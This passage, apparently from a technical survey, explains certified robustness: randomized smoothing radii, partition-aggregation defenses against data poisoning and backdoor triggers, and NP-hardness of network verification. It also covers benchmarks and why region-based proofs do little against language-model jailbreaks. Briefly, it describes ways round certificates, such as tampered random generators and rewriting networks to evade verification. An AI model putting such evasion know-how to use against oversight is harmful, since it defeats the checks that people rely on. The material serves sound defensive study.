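Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Distance here means the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input's numbers. For the valve at 0.501, R is about 0.1 × 2.65 = 0.265.

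The proof looks for the worst base classifier that could have produced the share p. Moving the input from x towards some point shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies in that direction. Places far along that direction become much more likely than before, so a classifier that may be wrong on only a share 1 − p of the original cloud loses the most votes if all its wrong answers lie there, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For a share p of the cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After a move of length r, the winning class keeps a share

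Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier with the same p loses fewer votes. Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius is the best possible for anyone who knows only p.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. It first runs the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class. It then runs the network on 100,000 fresh copies, counts the votes for that class, and calculates a lower limit on p that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. If the limit is above one half, the method uses it in the formula to calculate the radius, and returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains. If σ is 0.5 and p is known to be 0.99, the certified radius R is 1.16. If p is instead estimated from 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the lower limit is about 0.989 and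 R is about 1.145.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on p is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the cap would be 3.2σ.

The certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier returns the same class (P) for every change to the input with an ℓ2 size below R (A). This holds if the noise is Gaussian with the stated σ, the sample was not one of the unlucky 0.1%, and the program counts the votes correctly (T). T includes no assumptions about the network's size or design.

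*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic guarantees instead, argues that even a 0.1% risk of a false certificate is too high where security is critical, and that reducing it takes many more noisy copies. This default risk is too high for continuous use, since a system that certified ten camera frames a second could issue 36 false certificates an hour. But the risk can be reduced without more copies. With 100,000 unanimous votes, going from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ.

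Time is a bigger obstacle. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one photograph. Making a prediction without a certified radius requires far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

### How large the certified changes are

A radius of 1.16 sounds substantial when pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, though, and if an attacker spreads the change evenly over all of them, each may move by only

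1.16 / √150,528 ≈ 0.003

That is about three quarters of one grey level on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Brightening the entire picture by one level is a change of ℓ2 size 1.52, which falls outside the certificate.

The fewer values an attacker changes, the larger each change can be. The certificate still holds if an attacker turns one value from black to full brightness, or changes 100 values by about 30 levels each. A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels affects 7,500 values, and the certificate covers it only if it changes them by no more than about 3.4 levels on average, which would make it very faint. *Pinky Promise or Ironclad* (Szyller, 2026), a set of lecture slides on guarantees in machine learning, calls certified radii "still tiny for anything complex".

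Raising σ increases the radius, but the noise hides more of the image. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' classifiers labeled 67% of test images correctly at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius, was 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.

The base classifier must also be accurate on noisy inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply if the network was trained only on clean images. The theorem applies to any classifier, but most existing ones would get small certified radii or none.

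Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided the retraining. They put a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier and treated the pair as the base classifier. Using two existing models, they certified 71% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) follows the same set-up and reports an ordinary accuracy of 88.6% for its classifier, so certified accuracy is roughly 18 percentage points lower even at this small radius.

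Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network, rRCM, to recognise an image at any stage of the noising process, which removes the need for a separate denoiser. Their comparison on 500 ImageNet images includes DensePure, which cleans each noisy copy in several steps and repeats the process to take a vote:

| Method | Certified at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | Time per image |
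|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 67.0% | 49.0% | 37.0% | 19.0% | 1 min 20 s |
| Denoiser plus classifier, as in Carlini and colleagues | 76.2% | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% | 3 min 52 s |
| DensePure, five votes per copy | 77.8% | 64.6% | 38.4% | 18.4% | 52 min 20 s |
| rRCM, largest version | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 1 min 41 s |

The denoiser row shows 61% at radius 0.5 instead of the published 71% because Lei and colleagues re-ran the method with a smaller classifier (81.35% ordinary accuracy) and 10,000 noisy copies. The published 71% is still the better figure at that radius. Testing on 500 images also gives a sampling error of about four percentage points either way, so only the gains at radius 1 and above are clearly real. At radius 2, the best of these methods gives no useful certificate for two thirds of the images.

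Part of the problem is that the same noise level, σ, is used for every image. With 100,000 noisy copies, σ = 0.25 can't certify any radius above 0.95, while a much larger σ hides the fine detail needed to classify some images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses an extra model to choose σ for each input, which adds 60% to the computation at run time. The proof then also requires the chosen σ to stay constant around the input, because otherwise an attacker could change σ by altering the image.

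Lin and colleagues reduce the running time by approximating the network near the input with a linear function. They use this function to estimate how noise would spread the network's outputs, then draw the random votes from the estimated distribution. Since the network no longer has to process thousands of copies, certification ran up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. They give a theoretical argument that the certificates remain valid. But because the votes now come from an approximation of the network's behaviour, T must also include the assumption that this approximation is accurate, which the original method did not need.

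### Why high dimension is a barrier

Robustness proofs for images usually limit how much each value can change, which is called an ℓ∞ limit. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) gives the ℓ∞ radius from Gaussian smoothing as the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, where d is the number of values in the input. This is how the ℓ2 radius of 1.16 became an ℓ∞ radius of 0.003.

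In 2020, several groups looked for a kind of noise that might work better, with mostly negative results. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a noise distribution protects all base classifiers against changes of up to ε per value, its variance must grow in proportion to dε² for 99% of the pixels. With Gaussian noise and p = 0.99, certifying a change of eight grey levels per value on a 224 by 224 image requires σ ≈ 5.2. This is five times the range from black to full brightness, which is too much noise for any classifier to recognise anything in the image.

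*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that for ℓp norms with p above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the number of input values. As d grows, noise drawn independently for each value from another distribution does essentially no better than Gaussian noise.

The limit is less severe for ℓ2 itself, where Gaussian noise leaves a ceiling of around 5σ on the certified radius in any dimension. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound by Wu and colleagues that multiplies 5/√d by roughly the typical length of the noise vector. For Gaussian noise that length is about σ√d, so the √d factors cancel.

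Cohen and colleagues argue that σ can also rise with resolution. If an image has twice as many pixels in each direction, averaging every block of four halves the noise, so a classifier can tolerate twice the σ and the certified radius doubles. Even if they are right, the allowance per value stays as small as it was at the lower resolution.

All these limits apply to methods that use only the vote share. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves that no such method can certify useful accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius beyond the order of 1/√d, and suggests using more information about the base classifier to get past this limit. One existing method that did so was 100 times slower. Methods that look inside the network also lose what made smoothing attractive for large models, which is that it needs only the network's outputs.

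### Voting among models trained on separate data

Noise can protect training data as well as inputs. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies the noise to training labels, randomly flipping some of them so that each model in the vote is trained on a different noisy set. Training thousands of networks this way would take a great deal of computation, so the practical version is limited to linear classifiers, for which a formula gives the result of the vote.

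*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) takes less computation and needs no noise. A fixed rule, called a hash function, uses each training example's content to assign it to one of k parts. For images, the rule sums the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by k. The method trains one model on each part and outputs the class with the most votes.

An inserted or deleted example changes only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. For this to hold, the rule that assigns each example to a part must depend on that example alone, since otherwise one insertion could move other examples into new parts. Training must also be deterministic, because otherwise a model's vote might change without any attack. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

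Suppose 250 models are each trained on a separate part of a 50,000-image dataset, and they vote 180 to 70 for one class. Inserting or deleting one image affects only one model. At worst, that model's vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the margin of 110 by two, so 55 changes can tie the vote at 125 each. The prediction therefore withstands 55 insertions or deletions (0.11% of the data) if ties go to the original winner, and 54 if they go to the runner-up. Altering an existing image counts as a deletion plus an insertion and may affect two models, so the certificate covers only 27 altered images.

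The ensemble is guaranteed to return the same class for this particular input (P) even if an attacker inserts or deletes training examples, up to a certified number (A). This holds provided that the assignment rule and training are as described and nobody tampers with the trained models or the vote count (T). The attacker may know everything about the system and may write the inserted examples freely.

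A vote of 180 to 70 is optimistic for photographs. Levine and Feizi's results show how quickly the voters weaken as their share of the data shrinks. The last column gives the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy falls to 50%:

| Training data | Models | Images per model | Accuracy without attack | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
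| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 55.90% | 4 |

With 250 models on CIFAR-10, a single model is right only 35% of the time. The ensemble could in principle withstand up to 125 changes, but half of the test images are either misclassified or certified against at most five. The method works well on digits, which are simple enough that a model can learn something from 20 examples.

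Results are much better if the attacker can change labels but not images. Every model can then learn general visual features from all the images without their labels, and it needs the labels from its own part of the data only for the last step. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version kept 89% accuracy, and its predictions for at least half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels. It suits a company that collects its own photographs and pays outsiders to label them, but it gives no protection when the photographs come from strangers.

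*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the method by assigning each example to several models in a structured pattern, so that each model trains on more data. Further refinements of this kind may gain little. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs at least n clean examples to learn, then no method can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples among N. If the conjecture is right, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible, as long as its models use the most data-efficient learner possible. A defender could still tolerate more poisoning by collecting more data or finding a learner that needs less.

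A constant-factor improvement can still be useful. Levine and Feizi assume that one changed example is enough to change a model's vote, which is very pessimistic for a model trained on thousands. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many label changes each model actually withstands, then find the fewest an attacker would need to change the ensemble's result. If ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the original winner, the attacker has to change four votes. The older certificate guarantees the result against only three label changes, but if changing each model's vote takes 40 label changes, the result actually withstands 159.

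On CIFAR-10, ten models with this analysis withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels than 1,000 models without it, taking the median over the test images. Using fewer models means the ensemble needs far less compute to train and run. However, the main results cover only label changes and assume an idealised network of infinite width, whose training follows equations simple enough to solve. A real network behaves like the idealised one only if it is wide enough.

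Partition aggregation normally assumes that training examples are independent. This assumption fails for graphs such as power grids and social networks, where removing one link can affect many nodes. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to such graphs. It requires that changing any one label or link affects only one part of the partitioned data, whatever other labels or links change.

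### Bounding every weight that training could produce

An ensemble certificate applies only to an ensemble, but most developers want to deploy a single model. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) analyses ordinary training instead. The method computes a range for each weight that contains its value after training on any dataset the attacker could have produced. A verifier can then bound the model's output over all weights in those ranges, much as it does over a region of inputs.

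The ranges grow with each training step. In each step, the program computes a gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weights) for every example in a batch, then moves the weights by a small multiple of the average gradient. If a model has a single weight, the batch has 100 examples, the multiplier is 0.1, and the program limits each example's gradient to between −1 and 1, then replacing one example changes its gradient by at most 2, the average by at most 0.02, and the weight by at most 0.002.

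In the next step the weight is a range instead of a single number, so the gradients of the honest examples become uncertain too. That widens the range further, even if the attacker does nothing new. A batch of 10,000 would have made the first change a hundred times smaller, and fewer steps would have given it less time to grow. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) report in *Abstract Gradient Training* that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data. With this calculation, training typically takes less than twice as long.

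If the training run used the analysed procedure, starting weights and settings (T), the final weights lie in the computed ranges for every change to the training data within a stated limit (A). So any property that holds throughout those ranges also holds for the trained model (P). Because the ranges don't depend on a particular test input, one analysis can cover many predictions. It can also bound how often a backdoor trigger would work.

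The ranges soon become too wide to be informative. The method assumes that the attacker does the worst possible damage to every weight at once, though the examples that most affect one weight are rarely the ones that most affect another. Mohgaonkar and colleagues, whose own method competes with this one, describe its bounds as vacuous after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes, and say that the tests so far cover only small fully connected networks. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weak when there are many classes. They also offer an exact version, which encodes the whole training run as one optimisation problem. This problem needs a copy of all the weights for every training step, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially.

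Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that LabelCert, another exact method, works for idealised wide networks but only with a few hundred training examples. Their faster version handles image benchmarks the size of CIFAR-10, again for label changes and idealised networks. Certified training is therefore much further from deployed networks than smoothing is.

### Attacks outside the certificates

Szyller points out that ℓ2 certificates don't cover rotations or colour shifts, although neither would confuse a person. Even a faint tint changes every pixel, and a small rotation moves every edge in the picture.

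The certificate is also centred on the picture the system receives, which an attacker may already have changed. A large enough change may move the picture deep into a wrong class, where nearly all its noisy copies get the same wrong label, and the system then reports a wrong answer with a large radius. A large radius is therefore not evidence that the input is unaltered.

Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker's change just inside the radius can make the vote so close that the program usually abstains. Abstaining is harmless only if the system has a safe state to fall back on.

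For poisoning, the main gap is that the certificates cover too few changes to the training data. Sosnin and colleagues cite work in which poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to make a model produce errors the attacker chose. On CIFAR-10 that would be 500 images, and a vote among 250 models can't certify more than 125 changes, even if all the models agree. Partition aggregation also covers poisoning that plants triggers, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this assumes the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

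Smoothing depends on random numbers, so an attacker can also target their source. If the generator produced noise with σ = 0.25 while the program used 0.5 in the formula, every certified radius would be twice as large as it should be. An engineer could catch that by measuring the spread of the noise. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) demonstrates subtler attacks that alter the underlying generator to replace the noise distribution. The altered generator still passed the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard randomness tests at their default settings. The random number generator therefore belongs in the trusted base, along with the code that counts the votes.

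The vote count is a single point of failure in both methods, because an attacker who can rewrite the result doesn't need to change any votes. Partition aggregation does resist some tampering with the models themselves, since a swapped or corrupted model casts only one vote. An ensemble that votes 180 to 70 would also withstand the replacement of 55 of its 250 model files. This helps if the files are on separately protected machines, but an attacker who gets into a shared folder can replace all 250.

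## Why proofs get weaker as networks get deeper and larger

The leading verifiers settle every ACAS Xu query, but they still fail on many image classifiers. Faster computers help less than one might expect because finding a counterexample can be as hard as solving a large logic puzzle, and the bounds that let a verifier avoid a full search tend to get looser with every layer.

### A logic puzzle written as a network

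A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check, and if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means the running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size rather than exponentially. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

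The standard example is a puzzle called 3-SAT. Given a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. A ReLU network can encode any such puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network could solve all of them quickly.

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b" becomes a neuron that computes

ReLU(1 − a − b)

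If a and b are both 0, the clause is false and the neuron outputs 1. If either is 1, the neuron outputs 0. In a clause that contains "not a", 1 − a replaces a. If the clause has a third variable, the neuron subtracts that as well.

A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which creates a loophole. At a = b = 0.5 the neuron outputs 0, although neither variable is true. To close the loophole, the network includes this term for each variable:

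a − ReLU(2a − 1)

The term equals a when a is at most 0.5, and 1 − a when a is larger, so it is zero only when a is 0 or 1.

The output y is the sum of these terms. None of them can be negative, so y is 0 only if every variable is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. If a verifier tries to prove that y is always greater than 0, any counterexample is a solution to the puzzle, and a proof means that the puzzle has no solution.

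With the clauses "a or b", "not a or b" and "a or not b", the counterexample is a = b = 1. Adding "not a or not b" leaves no solution, and y never falls below 1. Two variables have only four combinations to try, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰. (A fast method does exist for puzzles in which every clause has two variables, so the hardness proof needs clauses of three.)

Katz and colleagues published a proof of this kind with Reluplex in 2017, but the term they used to force inputs to 0 or 1 also allowed other values. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the proof and showed that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer. They also traced the difficulty to the ReLUs, since the problem becomes easy once it is known which side of its bend each ReLU is on.

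### What worst-case hardness implies

If P ≠ NP, as most theorists believe, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every network. An engineer can't use this limit to predict whether a particular network will be hard to verify.

The ACAS Xu networks show how large the difference can be. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces on which it is linear. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give the largest possible number of pieces as roughly

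n^(hd)

for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons. With five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, that is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Yet the best verifiers settle most ACAS Xu queries in seconds, because good bounds rule out huge numbers of pieces at once.

However, Froese and colleagues prove that, for the worst networks, no method can do much better than going through the pieces one by one. They assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Limiting only the number of inputs or only the number of layers does not remove the difficulty.

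*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, no exact verifier can be fast on average for every network after random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is added to every weight. The difficulty therefore does not depend on perfectly aligned weights that training would never produce. The proof starts from puzzles that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of the clauses false in every attempt. The gap between the two cases grows with the number of clauses, so the noise almost never changes the answer. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, so evidence about those has to come from experiments.

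Verification becomes harder when it must account for tampered weights. If a network has no ReLUs and its weights are fixed, checking it over a range of inputs is easy. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), letting the weights vary, even by a tiny amount, makes the problem as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers, which is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. This happens because weights in successive layers multiply each other, so the equations are no longer linear.

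### How bounds loosen from layer to layer

Bounds are the usual way around a full search, but their errors build up. Take a layer with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two outputs:

(x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2

Each output lies between −1.41 and 1.41. A second layer that does the same calculation turns them back into x₁ and x₂, so the true range is again −1 to 1. Interval bounds give −2 to 2 because they treat the two intermediate values as unrelated. Every further pair of layers doubles the computed range, so after 20 layers it is 1,024 times too wide.

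Interval bounds also get looser as layers get wider. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) shows that for layers of n neurons that randomly rotate their inputs and have no ReLUs, the bounds grow by a factor of about √(2n/π) per layer. With 100 neurons the factor is 8, and after five layers the computed range is about 4,000 times too wide. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) gives a similar result for untrained two-layer linear networks. With 500 neurons in the middle layer, the true range is on average 5.6% as wide as the computed one.

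Linear relaxation avoids this error because it keeps track of x₁ and x₂. Its errors come from ReLUs whose inputs may be positive or negative, because the straight lines that replace these ReLUs leave some slack. This slack widens the range of inputs to the next layer, so the lines there fit less well.

Researchers have tried to reduce the slack by bounding several neurons together, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that this cannot always work. In their example, two neurons in a middle layer output u₁ and u₂. Either can reach 2, but only while the other is 0. The rest of the network computes

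|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

which never falls below 1 for any pair that actually occurs. A relaxation describes the possible pairs with linear inequalities, and a region described in this way always contains the straight line between any two of its points. Since it has to include (2, 0) and (0, 2), it also includes the midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0. The verifier can't even prove that the output stays above 0.5.

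Mao and colleagues show that even the tightest relaxation of this kind gives inexact bounds for some networks, and that the error can be arbitrarily large. Treating any fixed number of neighbouring layers together doesn't solve the problem. Exact bounds are possible if the verifier splits the input region, or if carefully chosen neurons are added that leave the network's function unchanged.

### Unstable neurons

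A verifier has to do more splitting when more neurons have an input that changes sign within the region. These neurons are unstable, and *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) calls the others stable. Twenty unstable neurons can produce about a million cases, and 40 can produce about a trillion.

Loose bounds add to the problem because a verifier works from a computed range for each neuron, which can be wider than the true range. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) explains that the verifier may have to split a neuron into cases whenever its computed range includes zero, even if the neuron's input never changes sign. Depth therefore adds neurons and also makes more of them look unstable.

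Networks of similar depth can still differ in how hard they are to verify. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks of similar depth and structure for handwritten digits, traffic signs and the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network had far more unstable neurons, and each split improved its bounds only slightly.

Choosing which neuron to split first can save time. *Learning to Split* (2025) trains a program to make this choice and reports average savings of 6% to 56% on ACAS Xu, compared with the built-in rules of the verifier Marabou. If every extra unstable neuron doubled the work, a saving of 56% would let the verifier handle about one more unstable neuron in the same time.

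Two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to make a given property harder to prove. It turns stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the network's outputs. A simple identity shows how this is possible:

ReLU(z) = ReLU(2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z))

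Suppose z lies between 1 and 3. The neuron on the left is stable, so it needs no split. Both inner neurons on the right switch at z = 2, so both are unstable. Linear bounds are exact on the left, but on the right they give an upper limit of 2.5 at z = 2, where the true value is 2.

The 2026 competition included 120 instances from ReluSplitter, some on original networks and some on rewritten ones, and allowed three times as long for the rewritten ones. Because rewriting can make a network harder to verify without changing its behaviour, a failed proof is weak evidence that the network is unsafe. A supplier could also rewrite a network in this way to avoid scrutiny.

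### Networks trained to be certifiable

Developers can also make verification easier through certified training. This reduces both the network's errors on the training examples and the worst error that the computed bounds allow in a region around each example, which pushes the weights towards values that give tight bounds. Krukowski and colleagues note that interval bounds, the least accurate kind, have produced the best results in certified training.

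For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers in this way. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. A radius of 2/255 means that every pixel value can change by up to two levels on the 0–255 scale.

| Data and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
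|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Networks trained for certification at a larger radius are much less accurate on ordinary inputs. The standard-width CIFAR-10 network trained for a radius of 8/255 misclassifies 43% of unaltered images, compared with 16% for the one trained for 2/255, and few safety engineers would accept either error rate.

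At 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy. These results don't show which network is more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on one picture in seven. If every picture that timed out were robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.61% and the standard network's would be 72.62%.

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing time without producing a proof or a counterexample. Kaulen argues that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation.

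### What benchmarks mean by scale

Reports of progress often give the number of weights in the largest network that a verifier can handle. That number means little without the number of inputs that may vary and the size of the changes. These are some of the larger networks in the 2026 competition:

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs that may vary | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Any value from −2 to 2 |
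| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | One grey level per value |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Camera moves of about 0.01 mm |
| VGGNet-16 (photographs) | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | From a single pixel to the whole picture |

The largest lattice network has almost 900 times as many weights as the larger vision transformer. But it has only two inputs and a special structure, and most of its weights are zero.

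VGGNet-16 is a full-sized photograph classifier, and its benchmark consists of 18 queries. The easiest let the attacker alter only a single pixel. This leaves most neurons stable, so a proof is possible despite the network's size. A verifier that proves one of these queries can be said to have handled a network with 138 million weights, but that proof does not cover an attacker who can alter the whole picture.

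Transformers, the design behind current language models, are also difficult to verify because they multiply computed values together and use several nonlinear functions besides ReLU. The vision transformers in the benchmark have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. These models classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

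The object-detection benchmark is simplified in similar ways. Its designers replaced most of YOLOv2, a widely used detector, with a much smaller network. A query counts as proved if the detector still finds the object with at least one of its boxes, even if the others are wrong. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, conclude that verifiers are practical only for relatively small networks, far smaller than any modern foundation model (a large pretrained model that developers adapt to many tasks).

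### The set of all pictures of a pedestrian

Verification would need a specification even with unlimited computing power. Numerical ranges are enough to specify properties of ACAS Xu because each input is a meaningful quantity, such as distance or speed. The inputs from a camera are pixel brightness values, and no formula states which combinations of them show a pedestrian.

Developers therefore verify small regions around labelled photographs instead. If a pedestrian takes half a step, the edges in the picture move by several pixels and many values along them change by dozens of grey levels, so the new picture is far outside a region that allows each pixel to change by only two. A network could have a certificate for every photograph in its test set and still miss a pedestrian carrying an umbrella. Certified training does not solve this problem, because it only makes proofs about the small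 regions easier.

Generative models can represent larger and more meaningful changes. In one competition benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four other numbers that control the scene, and produces a picture of a car that far ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the input distance. Another benchmark joins a generator to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for changes in the surroundings.

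Such a precondition is easy to read, and five inputs are far easier to split than thousands. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce. If no setting of the four scene numbers produces a sticker on the car's rear window, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who puts one there. T must therefore include the assumption that the generator can reproduce everything the camera might see, and nobody knows how to prove that. Simulators have a similar weakness. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot arm for catching space debris whose requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation until tests on physical hardware revealed gaps.

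Another response is to prove properties only of small controllers whose inputs have a clear meaning. The cersyve benchmark covers control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 weights. Each task includes a network that marks certain states as safe. The verifier checks that every marked state satisfies the safety limits and that the controller never moves the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe indefinitely, provided the model of its motion is correct. The check covers the entire permitted range of states, not just regions around examples.

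Corsi and colleagues apply the idea to robots that use foundation models. A large controller interprets the camera image and the spoken or written task, then passes a short list of numbers to a safety module with two layers of 32 neurons. The module also receives readings from simple sensors, such as 11 laser distance measurements, and chooses the final action. The safety property has to hold for every list of numbers the controller could send, so tampering with the camera image or the instructions can't cause a violation as long as the distance readings are accurate.

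The guarantee is probabilistic and covers only part of the module's input space, so a separate run-time check handles the rest. With that check, Corsi and colleagues recorded no safety violations in any of their test environments. The method works for requirements such as "don't drive into anything closer than half a metre", but not for "give way to a pedestrian waiting at the kerb", because laser distances can't distinguish a pedestrian from a post. That judgement remains with the large controller, which no verifier can check.

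## What can be guaranteed about language models

A language model is a network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It reads the text so far, scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. An attacker who can only type tries to find a jailbreak, a prompt that makes the model do what its developer trained it not to do. Proofs over input regions, the method that works for ACAS Xu, have so far ruled out very few of these attacks.

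### Why a box around a prompt proves little

Tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Verifiers instead draw boxes around each token's embedding, the list of numbers the model converts it into. Most points in such a box correspond to no token, so a small box contains no prompt other than the original. A box large enough to include a synonym also includes many points that correspond to no token, and the property may fail at one of those even if it holds for every real prompt in the box.

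Testing every possible prompt is not a feasible alternative. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

The output is no easier to specify. For an image classifier, the postcondition is that the model outputs the right class. The nearest equivalent for a language model is that the most likely next token stays the same, which is usually the wrong requirement. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word with a synonym and found that the model's predicted next token changed 21% of the time. Few of those changes would matter. Conversely, a dangerous answer can begin with a harmless word, because the harm builds up over hundreds of tokens. A proof would have to cover every possible output and check it against a formula for "instructions that help somebody make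 a weapon", and nobody can write that formula.

### What verifiers have proved about GPT-2

The verification attempts that have gone furthest are on the smaller versions of GPT-2. The smallest has 124 million weights, while the largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound what happens inside a transformer when all the embeddings of a prompt shift slightly. Much of the difficulty comes from attention, the step in which the model decides how much each token should draw on the others. An attention head, one of several units that do this in parallel, gives the tokens weights that add up to 1. Suppose a verifier has bounded three of these weights separately:

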